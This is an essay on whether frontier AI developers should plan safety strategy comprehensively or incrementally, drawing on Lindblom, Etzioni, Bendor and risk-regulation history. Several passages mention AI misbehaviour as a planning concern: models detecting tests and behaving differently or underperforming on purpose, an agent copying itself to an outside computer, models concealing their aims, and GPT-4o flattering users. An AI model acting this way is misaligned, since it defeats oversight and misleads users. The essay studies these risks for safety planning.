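# Incremental and comprehensive planning of safety strategy at frontier AI developers

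## What are comprehensive and incremental strategy, and when is uncertainty deep?

Comprehensive planning and incrementalism are two ways for an organisation to arrive at a strategy. In comprehensive planning, the organisation sets its goals first, examines many options thoroughly, and fits its decisions into one overall strategy. In incrementalism, it compares a few options close to its present practice, takes a small step, and corrects it after seeing the result. Scholars of public administration drew this contrast in the 1950s, and business strategy researchers later took it up. It also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, which have to decide how to keep their models safe while the technology changes from month to month.

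Most of the evidence on the two approaches comes from government agencies and ordinary firms. When these organisations make a mistake, they usually lose money or time and can try again. A frontier developer might not be able to try again after some mistakes with a very capable AI system, so the findings apply only partly to frontier developers.

### The root and the branch

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic statement of the contrast in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to form a policy on inflation. The administrator could start by listing every value at stake in order of importance: full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings, the prevention of a stock market crash. He would rate all possible outcomes by how much of these values each would secure. He would then list every possible policy, from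 abolishing all prices and markets to removing all public controls, compare them using economic theory, and choose the one that scored highest.

The same administrator could instead aim mainly for level prices, take into account a few complicating goals such as full employment, and disregard most other values for the time being. Lindblom called this the "branch" method because it grows out of the existing situation, and he called the exhaustive procedure the "root" method because it goes back to fundamentals each time. *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a university teaching text from Texas Politics, explains that an administrator using the branch method usually looks only at policies that differ a little from those already in force. That shortens the list of options and narrows what he has to find out about each.

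Another teaching text, the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, sets out five contrasts between the methods:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The administrator settles values before analysing policies | The administrator chooses values and policies together |
| Means and ends | Ends come first, then a search for means | Means and ends are not distinct, so means-end analysis has limited use |
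| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the desired ends | Analysts agree on the policy, though perhaps not on its purpose |
| Scope of analysis | Every important factor | Important outcomes, options and values drop out |
| Role of theory | Often heavy reliance | A succession of comparisons largely replaces theory |

For a safety team, the two methods differ most clearly in how they test whether a policy is good. Suppose that some staff at a developer worry mainly about criminals misusing a model and others worry mainly about the model escaping human control. The root method would require them to rank these dangers before judging any measure, while the branch method lets them agree to guard the model more closely against theft without ranking the dangers. However, agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that a measure works. Lindblom accepted drawbacks of this kind because he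 thought the root method impossible for any complex problem.

### Comprehensiveness as a matter of degree

Business researchers turned Lindblom's two types into a scale. In a 1984 article, James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell defined comprehensiveness as the extent to which organisations "attempt to be exhaustive or inclusive in the making or integrating of decisions", as quoted in Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). Integrating decisions here means making them fit one another and an overall strategy.

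The definition covers two activities, and later authors disagree about whether they belong together. Forbes (2007) uses "comprehensiveness" for the extent to which top executives systematically gather and process information from outside the firm, and leaves out integration. Ismail and Zhao (2017), in *Comprehensiveness in Strategic Decision Making*, include integration along with the depth of analysis and the range of alternatives. A company with excellent market research but poor coordination between departments is therefore highly comprehensive by Forbes's definition and only partly so by the other two. When researchers report that comprehensiveness helps or harms firms, readers need to check which of these things they measured.

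### Three choices inside one opposition

The words "comprehensive" and "incremental" each combine answers to three questions: how much to analyse before deciding, how tightly to link decisions, and how large and how reversible to make each step. Lindblom's administrator on the root method analyses everything, links every decision and may end up with a drastic reform. On the branch method, he analyses little, links decisions loosely and takes small, reversible steps. A planner can also answer each question independently of the other two.

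The amount of analysis means how many options people consider, how deeply they study each one and how much information they gather. Ismail and Zhao argue that the pace of decisions is separate and has its own causes, such as the experience of the people involved, though critics often assume that more analysis means slower decisions. Eisenhardt found that the faster deciders among eight microcomputer firms used more information than the slower ones. The University of Utah text says that incremental policy change does not excuse sloppy analysis.

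A company can link its decisions tightly with hardly any analysis. For example, a founder who makes every department follow one untested conviction runs a highly integrated company. The opposite of tight integration is loose coupling, in which units can change their decisions with little effect on one another. If the team that tests models can rewrite its schedule without the security team having to do anything, the two are loosely coupled in that respect, even if each studies its own problem carefully.

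The size of a step also doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A reorganisation of the whole staff is a large step, but managers can undo much of it the following year. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) may take an afternoon's work, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. So advice to take small steps needs the further advice, given in the University of Utah text, to enlarge future options and avoid closing them. Some AI developers describe their approach as iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems in stages to learn from their use. The term doesn't specify how much a company studies each system before releasing it, or whether the company could take a release back.

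The Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood protection and fresh water, is comprehensive in its analysis but closer to Lindblom's branch method in the size of its commitments. Its planners have adopted methods that test possible strategies against a wide range of futures. They then commit to a first set of actions, prepare further ones, and monitor conditions to decide when to take them. The sea usually rises slowly enough for monitoring to give them years of warning, which a frontier developer may not have.

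### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much analysis can achieve depends on what people can know. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot form such a group, generally because the situation is largely unique. An insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses will burn down, even though it cannot tell which ones.

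A frontier developer faces both. Users try to misuse a chatbot many thousands of times, and the company can estimate from samples how often its filters catch these attempts. It has no comparable group of cases for estimating how likely the first AI system able to run a laboratory is to turn against the people in charge of it. Knight thought that grouping reduces even true uncertainty somewhat, because errors in many separate judgments tend to cancel out. He also remarked, about calculations that involve objective probability, that an intelligent person would hardly treat any single case as wholly isolated, except a decision that stakes the person's whole fortune or life. A possible catastrophe resembles that exception, and grouping helps little there because no later cases could make up for the loss.

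Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knight's uncertainty, which requires that the odds be unknown. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND on very long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to assign to its main variables, or how to value different outcomes. A decision can therefore be deeply uncertain even when every party is confident in its own odds, if those odds conflict and nobody can settle the disagreement.

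Simpler methods work when uncertainty is milder. A city planning its rubbish collection can rely on the past, and a shopper choosing a checkout queue can weigh probabilities. A driver who cannot estimate the chance of rain, but knows to prepare for it, can keep an umbrella in the boot. Uncertainty is deep when planners cannot narrow the plausible futures to a handful, or when they suspect that the decisive event is one nobody has thought of.

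Most forecasts of traffic through the Channel Tunnel overlooked this. They left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices in response. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. A more exact estimate of how many people wanted to cross the Channel would not have fixed the error, because the forecasters' model of the market was wrong.

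Environmental dynamism, the rate and unpredictability of change in an organisation's surroundings, is different from deep uncertainty. The microcomputer industry was highly dynamic in 1984 and 1985, when Eisenhardt did her fieldwork there. Yet its executives could check their bookings and cash flow every week and find out fairly soon whether a decision was going badly. An AI developer has no equivalent figure to show whether its safety measures would hold against a much more capable model. This limits how far lessons from fast-moving industries apply, even where the speed of change looks similar.

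Lempert and colleagues conclude that planners facing deep uncertainty should look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, rather than the best strategy for the most likely future. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls the latter approach "predict-then-act". Analysts can compare strategies by calculating regret, the difference between what a strategy yields in a given future and what the best strategy for that future would have yielded. A strategy can have low regret in nearly every future without being the best strategy for any of them.

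Robust strategies often change as information comes in. An adaptive plan specifies in advance how the strategy will change. It sets out the first actions and the signposts, which are indicators that people watch to learn whether the plan's assumptions still hold. It also sets triggers, which are the signpost values that set off later actions, and says what those actions are.

### What frontier developers cannot agree on

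Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the idea of deep uncertainty to AI companies and the bodies around them. He argues that these parties may be unable to agree on the underlying probabilities, and therefore on how much prevention is adequate. The disagreement is clearest in forecasts of how fast AI will progress.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, May 2026, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition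 requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These dates are more than two decades apart, partly because they describe different events. But someone who held both views would have to believe that AI could take over its own development around 2028 and then need some twenty more years to master the other professions. Many people who expect the first event think the second would follow quickly. So the forecasters probably disagree about how automated research affects progress elsewhere, which means they disagree about the model of the system as well as the odds. This matters to a safety team because it affects whether a five-year research project will finish in time to be useful.

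Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can verify a model's aims. A model may behave well in a test because it has the aims its developer intended, or because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Some researchers hope that tools for examining a model's internal workings will distinguish these cases, while others doubt that the tools will be reliable enough by the time companies need them. Until someone settles this, two competent people can draw opposite conclusions from the same good test result about whether to release the model.

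The remaining unknown is how rivals will behave. Mengesha notes that a provision of Anthropic's allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, which made its caution depend on a competitor's. He also cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund and must reach a threshold to avert a disaster. When the threshold or the consequences of missing it were uncertain, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes, because each expected the others to give less. The games are only a rough guide to how a few large companies will behave, since their leaders know one another and can talk, but the companies face the same difficulty.

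### The safety work of a frontier developer

Safety at a frontier developer is several kinds of work, and companies divide it among their teams in different ways. By function it comprises:

- Alignment research, which produces training methods, and tests of those methods, meant to make a model pursue the aims its developer intends.
- Capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, and in particular whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research.
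- Safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and checks on accounts, which make it harder for users to get dangerous help from a model.
- Information security, which protects the model's weights and the company's research secrets from theft by outsiders or staff.
- Monitoring, which supplies records and warnings of what models and their users are doing, both inside the company and after release.
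- Policy, which writes the company's rules on when to train, release or hold back a model, says who decides, and handles dealings with governments and other developers.

The main document on the policy side is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A finding by the evaluation team can require the security and safeguards teams to meet a higher standard before the company goes ahead. According to Mengesha, current policies also name the bodies that decide and call for documents such as capability reports and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To write one for a highly capable model, a developer may need test results from the evaluators, evidence from the safeguards team that its filters withstand attack, an account of how well the weights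 are protected, and an argument from alignment researchers about how the model will behave when nobody is checking.

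## What is the argument for small, loosely linked steps?

To write a safety case, a developer has to combine the work of several teams into a single argument. Lindblom thought that no person or central office could do this well on a complex matter. He thought an organisation could often do better if its members took small steps separately and corrected one another along the way. His argument rests on four premises, about what people know, how they find out what they want, how they come to agree, and who catches their mistakes. Some of these premises fit safety work much better than others.

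### Lindblom's four premises

An administrator never knows enough to compare every possible policy, and he knows least about the policies furthest from anything people have tried. Lindblom argued that a succession of small steps protects him from lasting mistakes. He has learned from earlier steps what similar ones are likely to do. He doesn't expect any one policy to settle the matter, so he can avoid big jumps whose results no one knows enough to predict. Each new step also lets him test the predictions he made at the last one, and he can usually correct a mistake sooner than if his steps were far apart.

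Most of this argument depends on seeing the results of one step before taking the next. A team that adjusts a misuse filter can often see within days whether it blocks more harmful requests or annoys more ordinary users. But after changing how it trains a model to be honest, a team may wait much longer to find out whether the change worked, and may never get a clear answer.

The premise about values is that people discover them by choosing. Lindblom imagined an official who has to move tenants out of tenements due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find people suitable homes, avoid friction in the districts they move to, and use persuasion where he can. He can't say in the abstract how much delay a better flat is worth, but he can choose between two actual plans that are alike except that one is faster and the other houses people better. He also doesn't have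 to weigh any value on which the plans don't differ.

Safety staff are often in the same position. They would struggle to say how many chemistry students a model should be allowed to wrongly refuse in order to stop one poisoner, but they can compare two settings of a filter. However, because they judge only the difference between the available settings, they may make twenty such comparisons without ever asking how much risk they accept in total.

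Lindblom argued that people can support the same measure for different reasons. In the United States, for example, liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to extend it to reduce union demands for private pensions. Neither side would have got the measure if each had needed to accept the other's goals first. Lindblom concluded that when people disagree about ends, their agreement on a policy is the only practicable test of it. Agreement is a reasonable test for questions about what people want, but not for questions of fact, such as whether an attacker can break a filter.

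The last premise is that other people will notice what the administrator leaves out. Lindblom expected this because nearly every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the system. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that such a system often takes fuller account of a whole society's values than a planner who tries to think of everything. He called the process partisan mutual adjustment, in which people with different interests respond to one another's decisions without anyone in overall charge. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* contrasts this with central coordination, in which information flows to the centre and instructions flow out. Under mutual adjustment, independent units pass information directly to one another. This differs from decentralisation, which still implies a centre.

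The argument for loose links rests mostly on the premise that people can object to decisions that would harm them. Of the argument's premises, this one is the hardest to apply to a frontier developer. The security team can object when another team's plan exposes the model's weights, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are outside the company. They can't object to a decision they don't know about, and a developer may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

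### What Lindblom separated in 1979

Critics tended to attack all of this as one doctrine. Twenty years later, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", Lindblom separated incremental politics, or changing policy by small steps, from the ways of analysing a policy before adopting it, and he distinguished three forms of analysis. Simple incremental analysis is limited to options that differ slightly from the status quo. Disjointed incrementalism is the fuller set of shortcuts that make up the branch method, including focusing more on ills to cure than on ideals to reach and dividing the work among many partisans. Strategic analysis, the broadest category, includes any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyse completely.

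Lindblom defended strategic analysis most firmly. He argued that nobody completes a comprehensive analysis of a complex problem, so the choice is whether to leave things out deliberately or by accident. A safety team can accept this without committing itself to small steps. For example, it could study only the five most damaging ways a model might fail and then recommend a drastic measure against one of them.

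Lindblom treated partisan mutual adjustment, in which independent decision-makers shape policy by responding to one another, as separate from the size of a policy change. A government with many independent centres of power can make a large change, and a dictator can make a small one.

Lindblom also qualified his claim about watchdogs. He now thought mutual adjustment worked poorly on what he called the grand issues, such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations, because dominant groups shape opinion and keep some options out of discussion. A similar problem exists at a developer, where teams can argue over how to test the next model and correct one another's plans while all taking for granted that the company will build it.

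### How executives and organisations proceed in pieces

Lindblom wrote about government, but his article reached business readers early. The economist John Kay recalls that Igor Ansoff, an early champion of formal corporate planning, included it in a Penguin collection on business strategy. When Kay reopened the book, he found that Lindblom's article was the only one in it still widely cited.

The management scholar James Brian Quinn gave the idea its best-known business form. In *Managing Strategic Change*, he drew on his study of how ten major corporations, including Xerox, General Motors and Pilkington, achieved significant strategic change. He called their approach logical incrementalism, which the book's publisher describes as "a sort of purposeful 'muddling'".

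In Quinn's account, a company makes its strategy through several subsystems, such as acquisitions, reorganisations and dealings with government. Each has its own lead time and required order of events. A company can't schedule an acquisition, for instance, until a suitable firm comes up for sale. Executives therefore let the subsystems move separately and combine the results later, when they know more. One executive told Quinn that he would start with vague concerns and think about an issue until he reached a conclusion that made sense for the company. He then suggested the idea without committing to its details, and launched parts of it when a crisis gave him the opportunity. He knew roughly what outcome he wanted, which Lindblom's administrator doesn't need to know.

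A developer's safety tasks also differ in how long they take. Building secure facilities can take years, while retraining a filter may take days. If the security team waited for the evaluators to settle which threats matter most, it would finish too late, so it makes sense to start on the parts that almost any later strategy would need.

Quinn's reasons for moving incrementally concern both learning and persuasion. Executives do it to get better information, to involve the people with the most specific knowledge and to avoid settling on a direction too early. They also do it to deal with personal resistance and political pressure, and to build commitment among those who must carry out the change. An executive who already knows the right answer might still go slowly for the second group of reasons, so they aren't evidence that going slowly leads to better answers. When a safety measure is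 urgent, the time spent winning people over is a drawback.

Much of Quinn's evidence came from what executives told him about their own companies. Johnson, another scholar of strategic change, warns that managers who advocate logical incrementalism don't necessarily practise it, and that their views are a poor basis for guidelines.

Henry Mintzberg avoided some of this difficulty by reconstructing what organisations had done. He defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, so he could compare what leaders intended with what followed. A deliberate strategy is one that leaders intended and carried out, while an emergent strategy is a pattern that forms without anyone intending it. Most strategies combine the two, since leaders may set broad limits and let others decide what to do within them.

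Mintzberg's *Tracking Strategies* collects six studies of businesses, two of government, and one each of an architectural firm, a university and a professor at that university. Mintzberg and his co-authors followed subjects including Volkswagen from 1937 to 1972, American strategy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973, the Canadian retailer Steinberg from 1917 to 1975, and Air Canada from 1937 to 1976.

The National Film Board of Canada, which Mintzberg tracked from 1939 to 1975, shows how a strategy can emerge without leaders drawing it up. One film ran much longer than planned, so the board distributed it through cinemas and learned how to market feature films. Other filmmakers took up the idea, and the board eventually had a feature-film strategy.

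Vietnam is a less encouraging case. The United States paid for part of the French war effort in 1950, then sent advisers, and had more than half a million troops in the country by 1969. Many of the steps were modest at the time, but together they led to a war that few people in 1950 would have chosen.

Mintzberg's histories show that emergent strategies exist and can matter a great deal. They cover a small and varied set of cases, and they don't show how often such strategies turn out well. A developer can also acquire a bad one without noticing. If it grants an exception to its testing rules before every release, its strategy is in effect to release models without full tests, whatever it has published.

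### Which of the claims hold

Each side in this debate could point to cases, so Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, turned Lindblom's informal theory into a formal model and deduced what follows from stated assumptions. He examined Lindblom's claims that it helps to work on the same problem repeatedly (seriality) and to have several decision-makers work on it (redundancy). Both claims are correct if there is no conflict across policy domains or if the conflict takes certain forms, but both are wrong under other realistic kinds of conflict.

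Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose a safety group has a 30% chance each month of finding an improvement to its monitoring of models. It has a 70% chance of finding nothing, so over three months its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Three groups working independently for one month have the same 66% chance. More attempts help, whether one group makes them in succession or several make them at once. (If the groups all share the same blind spot, their attempts aren't independent and the gain shrinks.)

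Domains can also conflict. The monitoring team, for example, wants detailed records of everything a model does, while the security team wants fewer stores of sensitive data that could be stolen. Suppose each new set of records improves monitoring by 2 points and worsens security by 3, while each deletion improves security by 2 and worsens monitoring by 3. Each team sees its own domain improve every time it acts, but after each has acted once, both domains are a point worse off, and after five rounds they are five points worse off. More groups searching for such improvements would only speed up the decline. Someone responsible for both domains would have turned down every step, because each one loses 3 points in one domain to gain 2 in the other.

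This is probably the most useful of Bendor's results for safety teams, because it makes the case for loose links depend on whether one team's improvements affect the others' work, which a company can check. If they don't, the team can experiment freely, but if teams undo one another's work, more experiments can make things worse, even when every team is competent and honest about its results.

Lindblom's best-known claim, that it is better to search for options close to present policy, is even weaker. Bendor, who calls this "local search", found the claim invalid in many empirically plausible contexts. The usual argument for local search is that people judge small changes more accurately than large ones. This is probably true, but small changes also have smaller potential benefits.

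Suppose half of all small proposals would improve matters by 1 point and half would worsen them by 1 point, while bold proposals are equally likely to improve or worsen matters by 10 points. A team adopts the proposals it judges to be improvements and otherwise keeps its present policy. If it judges small proposals correctly 90% of the time, it gains an average of 0.4 points per proposal. If it judges bold proposals correctly only 60% of the time, it still gains an average of 1 point per proposal, because it rejects more of the bad ones than the good ones and each success is worth ten times as much.

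The answer changes if only one bold proposal in ten would be an improvement. With the same 60% accuracy, the team loses an average of 3 points per bold proposal and should stay close to what it already does. Whether local search is the better choice therefore depends on how many bold proposals are good and how well people can judge them. These averages apply only if the team can absorb its losses and keep choosing, which it could not do after a catastrophe.

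Bendor returned to the subject in *Incrementalism* (2015) and concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had lasted well. Evidence had grown since 1959 that individuals are limited in what they can work out and that conflicting preferences affect policy. Lindblom's alternative, disjointed incrementalism, had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main parts (local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds) were flourishing in fields such as computer science and operations research. He now judged that he had been badly wrong to write in 1995 that incrementalism had faded away.

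In these fields, people often combine Lindblom's shortcuts with optimisation, which belongs to the comprehensive method. For example, to train a neural network, an algorithm usually makes many small changes to the network's weights, each calculated to reduce a precisely defined error. Small steps work well there partly because the algorithm can measure the error at every step, and a safety team seldom has a measure that good.

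In *Jonathan Bendor*, Clausen (2015) reports Bendor's advice to treat the methods as a toolkit, and describes a hypothetical hospital whose patients keep missing appointments. The team splits the problem among subcommittees, which discover that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72, and that some patients have no reliable childcare. Because the subcommittees work separately, the team then has to combine their findings into a new scheme, with on-site childcare and reminders that patients can schedule themselves.

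### Does the method suit only calm conditions?

Yehezkel Dror raised this objection in 1964, in "Muddling Through—'Science' or Inertia?". He argued that Lindblom's method of small changes is adequate only where present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. He also feared that officials would use a scholarly defence of muddling through as an excuse for inertia.

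Whether Dror is right about present policy depends partly on how many bold proposals would improve on it. If an organisation's policy is already good, few will, and most departures from it will do harm. If the policy is poor, a larger share will be improvements, and an organisation that considers only small changes will miss them.

Lindblom replied, most fully in 1979, that change by small steps need not be slow. A rapid sequence of them can change the status quo more and sooner than an occasional big reform. Small steps also provoke less opposition, so an organisation can take them more often. For instance, a security team that raises its spending by 10% every month will more than triple it in a year. This is a good answer to the charge that incrementalism can't produce large changes, but it conflicts with Lindblom's own account of why small steps are safe. If a team takes its next step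 before it can see the result of the last, it loses the chance to correct itself, and the steps add up to a large change that nobody has examined as a whole.

Incrementalists can also reply that problems without precedent are hard for everyone. Past steps teach little about such problems, but comprehensive planners have no better source of knowledge and may risk more on a mistaken theory. I think this reply succeeds against a planner who claims to have found the best policy, but it is much weaker against one who only wants to examine more possibilities before choosing a modest step.

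On inertia, *Lindblom's lament* observes that Lindblom wrote very little about doing nothing, although incrementalism implies at least some change. The article draws on later research in political science and cognitive psychology to explain why people favour the status quo so strongly. An incrementalist can fairly say that a team which never changes its safeguards isn't practising Lindblom's method. But Dror worried about how people would use the doctrine, and a team that compares only a few familiar options can easily end up keeping the most familiar one.

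Dror's conditions seem unlikely to hold at a frontier developer. A new model may bring dangers that earlier ones lacked, and current safeguards may seem satisfactory only because nobody has tested them against a capable enough opponent. The conditions hold better for some daily work. For example, people who run fraudulent accounts tend to adapt existing tricks, so staff can catch them by adapting existing checks.

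### Etzioni's mixed scanning

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni accepted much of Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning but thought that incrementalism left organisations without a direction. In 1967 he proposed mixed scanning, which he illustrated with a weather satellite that carries two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other takes detailed pictures of the few areas that the first has shown to need attention. A comprehensive planner would try to photograph the whole sky in full detail, while an incrementalist would look mainly where storms had recently formed and would miss a storm building somewhere new.

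Etzioni applied the same idea to decisions. An organisation makes a few fundamental decisions after a broad survey that leaves out detail, and then makes many small ones within the limits they set. It also needs rules for how much effort to give each level and when to return to the broad survey. He cited American defence spending, which roughly doubled as a share of national output when the Korean War began and then changed only a little from year to year. Those small adjustments followed from the earlier, much larger decision, though they would look like incrementalism to anyone who studied only the later budgets.

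An incrementalist can answer that an invasion prompted the jump in spending, not a comprehensive review. The history partly supports this. American officials completed NSC 68, a broad review calling for a large military build-up, in April 1950, but President Truman did not approve it until September, three months after North Korea attacked. The episode also gives some support to comprehensive planning, because the review gave the government a direction once the war made it willing to act.

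Lindblom's 1979 position on the broad survey was closer to Etzioni's than their dispute suggests. He welcomed wide-ranging and even utopian thinking about possible futures, as long as nobody mistook it for a complete analysis. A deliberately shallow survey also fits his definition of strategic analysis, because it is a chosen shortcut. Their remaining disagreement is over fundamental decisions. Lindblom doubted that people with conflicting values could settle these in advance, and Etzioni's mixed scanning offers no procedure for resolving such conflicts.

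Mixed scanning suits a developer's evaluators. They can run quick tests across many kinds of capability, then closely study the few where a new model does unexpectedly well. They will catch some dangers that a team checking only last year's list would miss. But the method works only if the quick tests pick up some sign of the danger, and they might not if a model performs below its real ability during testing.

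## When does learning by trial and error fail?

Lindblom's branch method depends on trial and error, which works only if people notice their errors soon enough to stop repeating them and if they survive those errors well enough to try again.

OpenAI made an error in 2025 that met all of these conditions. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI's own tests had looked good. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later added checks for flattery to its testing. Some people may have acted on the model's bad advice in the meantime, but the company could restore the old version.

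Each condition can also fail on its own. If a thief copies a model's weights and leaves no trace, the security team won't learn that its defences failed. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) note in *Averting Catastrophe* that persuasive evidence of harm from the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate. If someone used a model to make and release a contagious pathogen, the safeguards team would get clear feedback, but too late to prevent the deaths.

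### When small steps teach nothing

Keeping every step small may not be enough to meet these conditions. Dryzek and Ripley (1988) argue in *The Ambitions of Policy Design* that people need some theory of how a system works before they can tell which steps are small. A government may build a short stretch of motorway, find that it has jammed the roads leading to it, and then have to build much more motorway to clear them. A step can also be too small to make any difference, in which case it doesn't show whether the idea behind it was right.

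Dryzek and Ripley cite a 1979 article by Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner, "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All", for the danger of slippery slopes and for a problem with experiments. Incrementalists recommend trials because their theories are weak, but with a weak theory they can't know which other influences a trial has to control for. Dryzek and Ripley add that incrementalists also can't know how long to wait before judging the result.

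Learning by trial and error can fail when a danger appears only past a threshold. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work unsupervised for one hour, then two, then four, and finds nothing wrong. If the agent would need six hours to copy itself to an outside computer, those trials are almost no guide to what it will do with eight. If the company had worked out the six-hour figure in advance, it would know where to stop, but it couldn't get that figure from the trials.

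Trial and error also works less well when effects are delayed. If a company releases a model every two months and takes eight months to discover a flaw in its training method, it will have released four more models with the same flaw by then. It will probably have changed many other things too, which makes the cause harder to find. Goodin's *Political Theory and Public Policy* argues that both empirical and ethical theory should guide policy. This is good advice, but it's hard to follow in alignment research, where theories of how a model acquires its aims are still weak.

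Some projects produce nothing until they reach a minimum size. *Nonincremental Policy Making* (Schulman, 1975) described a class of "indivisible" policies that don't fit the incremental model, using crewed space exploration as its case. A tenth of the US Apollo programme's budget would not have put anyone on the Moon. A government that funded such a programme a little at a time, waiting for results before adding more, might give up before seeing any.

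A large project like Apollo still leaves room for trials. The government made one large commitment, but the engineers worked toward the landing in many small steps. They sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without landing, tested the landing craft in Earth orbit on Apollo 9, and took it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface on Apollo 10 before Apollo 11 landed.

Protecting a model's weights from a determined foreign intelligence service is probably indivisible in Schulman's sense. If a company secures nine of the ten ways into its network, the spies can use the tenth. A company that raised its security budget gradually, and checked after each increase whether thefts had fallen, might see no benefit and stop just before the spending would have started to work.

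### Technologies that become hard to change

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, identified another obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee much of the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, which can make even a survivable error very hard to correct.

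Refiners in the United States, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Refineries and car engines had been using it for half a century when regulators moved against it in the 1970s, and the country did not finish banning it from road vehicles until 1996. Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Public health experts had warned about lead in the 1920s, but people sometimes lack the will or the power to act on what they know.

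OpenAI faced a mild form of Collingridge's problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. So many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Those users mostly just liked the chatbot. If hospitals or power companies had built their procedures around a model, withdrawing it could itself be dangerous, and the company might hesitate to do so even after finding a serious fault.

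Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. A developer can do this by keeping the weights on its own computers and maintaining an older model that customers could switch to at short notice. This flexibility takes computing power and staff time, and would bring little benefit unless something went wrong.

The conflict between knowledge and control is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from the UCLA Law Review, argues that risk management has tended to work better where people understand how a technology causes harm, even if the technology is new. A bank can prepare for fraudulent emails written by AI because it already knows how such emails work. Developers have much less knowledge to draw on when preparing for a model that conceals its aims, since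 nobody has a settled account of how such a model would come about.

### Guard first, then learn

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, wrote a book about why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many warnings and some close calls. They recognised that trial and error was a poor fit for such technologies, because mistakes could affect whole regions or the planet, might be irreversible, and could go unnoticed for decades. There were also too many possible hazards to watch closely, including more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use.

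They began by assuming that American regulators had botched the job, and found a "surprisingly intelligent process" instead. Regulators used five strategies, though seldom all of them and not always well:

- They protected against the worst outcomes, both by preventing accidents and by limiting the damage from accidents they could not foresee.
- They erred on the side of caution while the size of a danger was uncertain.
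- They tested for harm in advance, so that they did not have to wait for experience to reveal it.
- They set priorities among risks.
- They learned from the errors that still occurred.

Together, these strategies revise Lindblom's method. People still learn by trial and error, but they first put protections in place so that a mistake is less likely to ruin them.

Of the cases Morone and Woodhouse studied, research on recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to using the whole system. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year to discuss safeguards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned the experiments it considered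 most dangerous and set stricter laboratory precautions for riskier work. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers then experimented within these limits, and some of their experiments tested how dangerous the work was. The results were reassuring, and the institutes relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s. By 1988, Morone and Woodhouse could report thousands of experiments with no known health problems.

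Bacteria can't detect that they are being tested, so a weakened strain that died quickly under realistic test conditions would probably also die quickly after an escape. Tests of a capable model may be less reliable, because the model might detect them and behave differently. A frontier developer can still start with strict limits and loosen them as evidence comes in, as the biologists did, but it needs tests that the model can't detect.

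The history of pesticides is closer to ordinary trial and error. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists checked the beekeepers' claims by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming.

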